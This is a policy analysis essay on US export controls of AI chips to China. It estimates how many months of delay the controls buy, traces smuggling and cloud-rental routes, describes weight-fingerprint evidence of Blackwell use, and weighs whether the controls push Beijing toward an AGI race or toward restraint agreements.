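Delaying China may be worthwhile even if it eventually makes all the AI chips it wants. Many supporters and critics of the controls agree that they are most valuable when first imposed and lose value as smugglers find routes, engineers learn to manage with fewer chips and Chinese suppliers improve. They disagree about how fast the value falls and what Washington should do in the meantime.

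### Use it, renew it or trade it

Smith and Burack of the Heritage Foundation write that controls "were never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely", only to prolong an American lead in a critical period. Jake Sullivan expected more, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes him calling export controls "a new strategic asset" that could weaken adversaries' forces over time. Harithas also expects the controls to matter more later, once a frontier model needs more chips than China can obtain. The controls' effect could fade or grow over time. Buyers learn to evade a particular rule, but a fixed limit also becomes stricter relative to the best chips whenever Nvidia releases a new generation.

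People who expect the value to fall give very different advice. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, describes the view of Anthropic and many China hawks that the United States has a limited window and should tighten everything now. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* makes a related complaint, comparing the controls up to January 2025 to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which lets China replace each piece before it loses the next. For example, Heim reports in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that news of the December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July, and that Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory for the next few years.

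Other analysts would change the policy. ITIF, a technology think tank, opposes sweeping chip bans in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) but would keep the controls on lithography, which it calls a significant chokepoint "in the near term". Chatham House would keep adding measures, such as checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and limits on what those users can ask for. An article in UnHerd suggests easing the controls to prolong China's dependence, but Beijing has refused most H200s, which makes that hard.

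RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that slowing China is useful only if the United States strengthens its own position in the time it gains. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls "undoubtedly bought time", but argues that they also led to a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence.

### From missing chips to months

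An illustration with invented numbers can turn a shortage of chips into time. Suppose the controls leave Chinese developers with a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have, and the compute used at the frontier triples every year. Chinese developers then reach any given amount of compute late by

ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

The ratio of natural logarithms (ln) gives the number of triplings in a factor of five. If the controls instead leave China with half the compute, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.6 years. It is reasonable to assume that compute triples each year, because Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

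Each further halving of China's compute adds the same seven and a half months, but cutting it from half to a quarter is probably much harder to enforce than the first cut to half.

The calculation so far gives the delay in reaching the same compute, not the same quality of model. Developers also find better methods, and Amodei guessed that these cut the compute needed for a given quality of model by a factor of about four a year. If China gets the methods at the same time as everyone else, a model of that quality becomes 3 × 4 = 12 times easier to build each year, and the delay shrinks.

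| China's compute is smaller by a factor of | Delay in reaching the same compute | Delay in reaching the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 30 months | 13 months |

The bottom row is close to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, which calculated that an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months (summarised in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The agreement may be partly luck, since Amodei's factor of four was a guess.

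The actual lead is about half as long, and the Institute for Progress attributes most of the difference to distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list other American help to Chinese developers: smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* illustrates how fast ideas spread with a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch still doubts that such copying can fully make up for a compute gap.

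Distillation also has a limit for getting ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the leader. If he is right, distillation can shorten the time the controls buy but never eliminate it.

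Developers can also shorten the delay by moving chips from serving users to training. Suppose China has a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have, but raises the share it spends on training from 20 to 50 per cent. Its training compute is then half of what it would have been, rather than a fifth, and the delay in reaching the same training compute falls from 18 months to 8. A country racing toward AGI might accept this trade, but a country that mainly wants to apply AI would be giving up what it wants most. For such a country, the main effect of a shortage of inference chips is fewer users and fewer AI agents at any one time, rather than a delay.

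### Measuring the gap

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Segal gives the same figures for cluster performance in 2025, and Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share at about 74 per cent. Rhodium Group puts the ratio at about six to one, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 covers only training compute. By the arithmetic above, the difference between ratios of 5 and 16 amounts to nearly six months of model quality, so what an analyst counts matters a good deal.

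None of these ratios isolates the effect of the controls, because American companies have far more money to spend and would have more chips than Chinese ones even under free trade. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive in China. On a fixed budget, that price increase alone would set a Chinese developer back by only about two months. This is probably too low, since some chips are hard to get at any price. At most, the controls account for the whole present lag of about six and a half months, unless Chinese developers would be ahead without them. So the controls probably delay China's best models by between two and six months, which is useful but much less than the compute ratios suggest.

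The gap between individual chips depends on American policy, so it can shrink without any technical progress in China. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best controlled chips were 23.6 times as powerful as the best uncontrolled ones, and that the latest policy change cut this to 3.54 times. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the old gap equalled about six and a half years of progress and the new one equals about two and a half.

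For applied AI, the remaining gap between permitted and banned chips is wider than it looks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes an Epoch AI index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. On that index, a banned GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equals eight permitted H200s, mainly because this task depends heavily on memory and links between chips. The figure is theoretical. When Epoch checked it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated rate.

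The H200 policy could have erased most of the American advantage. The Institute for Progress had warned that unrestricted exports would reduce the American lead in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. That didn't happen, because the United States limited the sales and China turned away most of the chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

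### How far behind are Chinese models?

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. According to Just Security, the average lag since 2023 has been about seven months. This stability is some evidence against both the view that the controls are quickly losing force and the view that they are starting to cripple Chinese AI. But compute is only one influence on the lag, so other changes, such as a growing American lead in spending, could hide a weakening of the controls.

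Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict these figures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the Index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The percentage comes from a ranking in which people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. Heffernan gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore small for ordinary conversation, but models that people rate almost equally in this way can still differ greatly on long programming jobs or hacking. The lag in months is the better measure for the race and military arguments, and the ranking may be better for everyday applications.

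Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could soon grow to nine months as the export controls tighten and American companies make distillation harder. If it does, it will be difficult to tell which of the two caused it.

### DeepSeek as evidence

Critics of the controls mention DeepSeek more than any other company. DeepSeek said it had trained its model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Chatham House attributes the lower cost to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the best chips.

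But DeepSeek did have good chips. Heim points out that mistakes in the 2022 rule had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, and he thinks this chip enabled DeepSeek's rise. The company's early success therefore reflects a badly written rule as well as clever engineering. Heim also compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or sell them everywhere. Similarly, a company short of chips may still train one good model, but it will run fewer experiments and have less capacity to serve users.

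DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. He had little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, so his remark is good evidence about DeepSeek, but it is weaker evidence about other Chinese developers. Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on China that Chinese start-ups lacked both compute and capital.

DeepSeek later seems to have gone to some trouble to get better chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes a report that unnamed people installed Blackwell chips in foreign data centres, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites a Reuters report in which an American official said DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia.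 Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. If they are true, DeepSeek still thought it needed the best chips despite its efficiency.

Chinese developers generally seem to agree. Epoch AI guessed in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* that they often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely to train large models from scratch.

### How much gets through

The largest known leak came through TSMC rather than through smuggled Nvidia chips. Heim reports that TSMC made about three million pieces of silicon for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, enough for chips with the combined power of about a million H100s. TSMC had failed to do basic checks on its customer.

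Estimates of smuggling vary widely. When Heim wrote in 2025, most were in the tens of thousands of chips. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, reports that Epoch AI has since put the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Trade statistics offer an independent check on one route. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often differ between countries for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much.

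Renting is easier to measure because it was mostly legal. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented foreign chips gave Chinese companies the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. Before the November rule, it expected rented chips to provide 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

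The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. Because the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, Chinese customers turn to suppliers that are independent at least on paper. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented them to Alibaba and others. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia audited Megaspeed and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips, but later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Rhodium Group notes that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List in November 2026.

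Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Cutting off both completely would therefore roughly halve that compute, which would add about eight months in compute or three in model quality, based on the table above. The November rule alone would add about four months in compute and two in quality if it removed every rented chip that the Institute for Progress expected for 2027 and China found no replacements.

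### The Blackwell fingerprints

A November 2026 study by Unemployment Labs, a small research group, offers evidence that banned chips helped to make some of China's best models. The group looked for traces of the hardware in the models' published weights.

A developer starts training by filling the model's weights with random numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...* explains that a chip divides this work among its processor blocks, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many blocks it has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their starting values. The researchers generated random numbers for different chip designs and checked which ones matched those traces.

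They found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* reports that older models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. The method also correctly identified the hardware behind all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

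This makes it very likely that the companies used Blackwells at least to create the models' starting weights. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying this "supports, without proving" that the companies also trained the models on Blackwells. They estimated that Kimi K3 and the larger V4 model each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, in clusters worth roughly $200 million to $300 million, but said they weren't confident about the number of chips.

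The weights don't show where the chips were. If the companies rented them in Malaysia, they probably broke no law at the time, and the November rule could make the next model much harder to train. If the chips were in China, someone probably smuggled them and the rule won't help. Either way, the study weakens both the claim that Chinese developers have caught up without American hardware and the claim that the controls have kept the best American hardware from them.

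### What is the time for?

In a race, the delay has to hold on one date, the day when someone reaches AGI. The military and economic reasons draw a smaller benefit every year. Another invented example shows the difference. Suppose the controls add 12 months to China's lag in 2027, and this falls by a fifth each year:

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added lag in months | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

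If the United States needs at least six extra months to turn AGI into a lasting lead, the controls succeed if AGI comes by 2030 and fail if it comes in 2031. A general who wants the PLA to have weaker models has no such deadline. He benefits in each of these years, and gets about two-thirds of the total benefit by the end of 2031 whether or not AGI ever arrives. The real cutoff would be less sharp, since nobody knows how long a lead has to be, but the value of the race reason still depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody can predict.

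The erosion isn't inevitable either. Rhodium Group compares two American policies. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the controls strictly, ends H200 sales and stops unlicensed rentals. The last column below shows the difference between them as time, again assuming that compute triples each year.

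| Date and Chinese chip production | US lead in compute with deals | US lead with strict enforcement | Extra delay in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 6 months |
| 2030, production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 13 months |
| 2030, production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 6 months |

Strict enforcement is worth more in 2030 than in 2027 if Chinese factories struggle, and about the same if they do well. The extra delay in model quality would be less than half as long in each case. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two. But they suggest that Chinese chip production, which the equipment controls affect most, will largely decide whether the asset loses value.

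If AGI is a year or two away, equipment controls hardly matter, because a factory needs years to turn new machines into large numbers of chips. Chip sales, smuggling and rentals matter much more. The harm from encouraging Chinese self-reliance would mostly come after AGI arrives, so someone who believes in very short timelines can reasonably ignore it. But strict enforcement would add only a few months to the US lead in model quality by 2027, so someone who supports the controls because of short timelines also has to believe that a few months are enough.

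A few months' delay might be important if AI systems start to build better AI systems without human help. Rhodium Group says the central disagreement in the debate is whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. CNAS (2026) raises the concern that Chinese developers are locking in gains from distillation just as this threshold approaches. Faster progress would also shorten the delay that a given shortage of compute causes. If a fixed model became 144 times easier to build each year instead of 12 times, a fivefold shortage would delay China by four months instead of eight. But the leader's advantage in capability on any given day would be just as large, and people would have half as long to respond to it.

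If AGI is ten or more years away, the priorities reverse, and equipment controls matter more than chip bans. ICLE cites the technology writer Ben Thompson as a leading sceptic that chip controls can last that long. The question over that period is whether China can make its own successors to today's chips. Only equipment controls have much chance of affecting that, and only if the allies keep them up for a decade. Chip bans are unlikely to decide who reaches AGI first, so weaker military models or slower hacking would have to justify their cost each year.

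## Could the controls push China into a race?

A delay of a few months isn't worth much if the policy that causes it also persuades China to race. Some critics think it will. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but warn that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the American story of a race takes hold. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo already sees a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Supporters of the controls worry about the opposite mistake of giving a determined rival the chips it needs in the hope of calming it.

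### Two models of pressure

Political scientists have argued about this kind of choice since the early Cold War. In 1950 John Herz described the "security dilemma". When a state arms to protect itself, it makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. They can all end up worse off even though none of them wanted a fight.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how an adversary responds to pressure. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, so pressure provokes the adversary and reassurance helps. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, the adversary wants to expand and looks for weakness, so a concession invites the next demand, as it did at Munich in 1938. The models imply opposite policies, and it is hard to know which one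 applies, since a frightened government and an ambitious one both arm themselves and complain of threats.

Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips nearly meet the second condition, because the same chips can train a model to repair software flaws or to exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Whether attack has the advantage depends largely on what AGI would let its first owner do.

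Washington has both tightened and loosened its chip controls, which allows a partial test of the two models. The spiral model predicts that Washington's 2026 offer of H200s would calm Beijing, while the deterrence model predicts that Beijing would take the chips and ask for better ones. Instead, Beijing rejected most of them and kept building its own. This doesn't refute either model. A government won't be reassured by an offer it expects to be withdrawn, and one preparing for a long contest may refuse foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers.

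### How the controls might provoke Beijing

Beijing could infer from the controls that Washington thinks AGI will decide the balance of power. A government that gives up billions of dollars in sales seems more serious than one that only makes speeches about winning. American officials also say openly that the race matters. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race that the United States "must stay ahead" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

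The controls are an unclear signal of American views on AGI, though. The first rules cited weapons and surveillance, and a government that thought chips would decide the future probably wouldn't have approved the H200. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributes the November rule to "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". Anyone in Beijing who agrees with him will learn little from the rule about how Americans view AGI.

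Other signals that America is pursuing AGI are clearer than the export controls. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Beijing would have noticed both even without the controls.

The controls might also make AI a matter of the Communist Party's survival. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". The Wall Street Journal reported two years later that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Governments treat strategic assets this way, but a government can want to protect its AI industry without wanting AGI first, and a party that values control so highly has reason to be wary of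 a system it might be unable to control. At Shenzhen, Xi called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The controls also weaken another possible restraint, commercial ties. Companies that profit from trade lobby against confrontation. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* calls Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls against China. Trade also lets Washington threaten to cut off China's supply of American chips if it races, but that threat is weaker if China has already lost them.

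Chip sales probably never restrained Chinese AGI research. Liang Wenfeng built up about 10,000 Nvidia A100s at his hedge fund while they were still legal to buy, which helped him when he later founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI. Commercial ties may restrain the two governments in a trade war, but that doesn't mean they restrain AGI research.

### Higher stakes over Taiwan

The most dangerous provocation concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best American AI chips. Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with those chips, it might take action against Taiwan that it wouldn't otherwise consider. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

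The controls could add to this danger by reducing what China would lose if Taiwanese chip production stopped. Suppose China gets 20 units of chips a year from Taiwan and makes 5 at home. It would then lose 80 per cent of its supply. If the controls had already cut the supply from Taiwan to 2 units, it would lose 2 out of 7, or 29 per cent. American companies would lose most of their new chips in either case, so with the controls in place, a stoppage would hurt the United States much more than China.

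These invented numbers leave out most of what China would lose in a war. Chinese chipmakers would probably lose their remaining access to Dutch and Japanese machines and parts, and China would put far more trade at risk than its chip imports are worth. Beijing also claimed Taiwan long before AI chips existed. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi presents the island as a major danger to relations with the US but does not publicly link it to chips. That doesn't tell us what his generals assume. Still, the danger Triolo describes comes mainly from the belief that AGI is near and will be decisive, and it would exist even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

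### Scarcity as a reason not to race

The controls could also make a race less likely, because a shortage of chips favours efficient models and ordinary applications. China already preferred applications before 2022, so the controls may have strengthened that preference but did not create it.

A simple inequality shows how provocation and scarcity interact. Suppose Beijing would race if

s × V > K

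where s is how much racing would raise its chance of reaching AGI in time, V is how much it would value that, and K is what it would give up elsewhere. If s is 40 per cent, V is 100 and K is 50, racing brings 40 for a price of 50, and Beijing doesn't race. If the controls halve s to 20 per cent, V has to exceed 250 before racing pays. Provocation would therefore have to make AGI seem more than two and a half times as valuable to overcome the shortage. The hurdle is higher still if scarce chips also raise K, because each chip used for the race is then a bigger loss to the rest of the economy. A leadership that feared for its survival might not weigh costs so calmly, but even a frightened government can't train models on chips it doesn't have.

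The two effects may not last equally long. A chip shortage discourages racing only until Chinese factories catch up with demand, but a belief that Washington wants to use AGI to dominate China could last for decades. Efficient methods would also help China if it later decided to race, because it could get more from each new chip. So the controls might make a race less likely in 2027 but more likely in 2032.

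### Chinese actions and Chinese words

Chinese interest in AGI began well before the controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have created it. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with government support, released a model in June 2021 with ten times as many weights as OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhu Songchun's institute for general AI dates from 2020.

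Several later steps fit the provocation argument better. The Politburo mentioned AGI in April 2023, Beijing's city government published its AGI measures in May, and Liang founded DeepSeek that summer. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so we can't tell from the timing how much these steps were a response to the controls and how much to seeing what American models could do.

Official reactions give a better idea of what Beijing thought the controls were for:

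| Event | Chinese reaction | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| First chip rules, October 2022 | The foreign ministry accused Washington of protecting its "sci-tech hegemony" | Complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 |
| DeepSeek's success, early 2025 | Pride in a Chinese company that had overcome restrictions | Xi met technology founders, including Liang, and called for self-reliance and applications |
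| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" | Threatened countermeasures, then extended its suspension of the minerals ban |

In these reactions, Beijing complained about harm to its industries, its companies and its right to trade, not about being denied AGI. In November 2026, the foreign ministry objected to the suppression of "China's high-tech industries" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)), and the commerce ministry's statement, carried by Global Times, didn't mention AGI either. These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing privately believes, because a spokesman has good reason to present China as a victim of unfair trade rather than a competitor for superintelligence. But the claim that the controls have convinced Beijing that AGI is decisive would need other evidence.

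The popular reaction to DeepSeek in China was closer to triumph than fear. The Ideas Letter quotes a widely shared Chinese post that called DeepSeek a "demon-revealing mirror" for American hegemony, a reference to mirrors in folklore that expose disguised spirits. People who believe Chinese ingenuity has already beaten the controls have less reason to demand an emergency programme. But one post can't represent public opinion, let alone the leadership's views.

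Investors evidently expected the November rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt the companies that would have to run a race to AGI. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), Bloomberg reports that shares in SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent the day after the rule, while those of the model developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent. Investors may be wrong, and a day's trading is weak evidence of Beijing's plans.

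China cited the export controls as its reason for complaining to the World Trade Organization, but that complaint had nothing to do with AGI. China is not publicly known to have cited the controls as a reason to start or expand an AGI programme, though Beijing might keep such a decision secret. The only evidence that the controls have already pushed China toward AGI is therefore rhetoric and forecasts. There is much better evidence that they pushed China to make its own chips, which would help it race later if it chose to.

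### What if the United States gets there first?

If Sullivan and Feldman are right that China would start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence, China's present aims are partly a response to American progress. China could then shift from applying AI to racing without any change in its leaders' ambitions.

Chinese history offers some support for the critics' warning that the controls could push China into a race. The Ideas Letter describes three shocks that sped up Chinese military and technology programmes: the American-led war against Iraq in 1991, the capture of an American spy plane's data in 2001, and Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance in 2013. Each shock showed Beijing how far ahead the Americans were, and none was an embargo. By this analogy, an impressive American model is more likely than another export rule to start a race, so the warning applies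 more strongly to the American effort to build AGI than to the controls.

The controls could still influence when China starts racing. In the essay that Kritik Bakis reprints, Sullivan and Feldman write that Beijing's choice will depend partly on how quickly it thinks AI is improving and how hard it expects catching up to be. A country that can copy a breakthrough in six months can wait for one without falling far behind. If the controls make copying slower, waiting becomes riskier, and Beijing has more reason to start early. But the controls also make an early start harder, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

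### Do the controls prevent agreements on restraint?

Triolo argues that American policy has blocked progress toward international rules on AI safety, which can't work without China. The Chinese ministries complained in November that the new chip rule went against what the two presidents had agreed.

Chip controls haven't stopped China from talking with the United States about the risks of AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did suspend talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it hasn't responded to chip controls the same way. The AI agreements are modest, perhaps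 because of distrust, and none of them limits what either country can build.

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a new forum, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also describes a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used less dramatic language, speaking of making good use of existing "AI dialogue mechanisms" and preventing misuse (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

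Bloomberg expected officials to hold the first dialogue around the Shenzhen summit and thought the dispute over chips might affect it. VOA and Reuters reports on the summit's results don't mention the dialogue, so it is unclear whether it took place.

The summit did produce an understanding on military AI, according to Bessent. He said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first standard seems to cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might let the drone choose on its own if the attack was small enough. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military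 AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

China's account was more general. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety, and the two sides promised an action plan for a stable relationship. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", but at the summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

The presidents reached this understanding three days after Washington announced its new chip rule, so the controls evidently didn't prevent it. There is no sign that they helped either. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that limits on chips would stay. The promise also required very little of either government, since neither had to give up any chips or models.

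### Chips in exchange for restraint

A serious limit on AI development would require both countries to give up much more, and supporters of the controls think they could help bring one about. Anthropic believes Beijing will be more willing to discuss safety when it is far behind. Rendall and colleagues describe a bolder plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to build a strong lead and then use it to create an international safety regime. They object that Beijing might not wait passively, and that an American government with such a lead might not care about safety.

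Both sides can cite the Cold War. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused despite the American lead, partly because the plan would have preserved the American monopoly during the transition. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It helped that the United States had something to give up, since it had deployed some of these missiles in Western Europe and Moscow badly wanted them removed. COCOM's embargo was in force that year, so technology controls and arms control can coexist.

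Chip controls can work like those missiles only if Washington is willing to lift some of the controls. But lifting them would also give China the chips it would need to break an agreement. Sullivan and Feldman think mutual restraint would be fragile because the two countries distrust each other, compliance is hard to check, and a country that cheated could gain a great deal.

Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them, because China would lose them if it broke its promise. Washington could still license some rentals under the November rule in return for inspections or limits on training. Beijing might well refuse an arrangement that left its developers dependent on American permission. Joint safety research would require less of both countries, since neither would have to trust the other with more chips. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other proposals fail.
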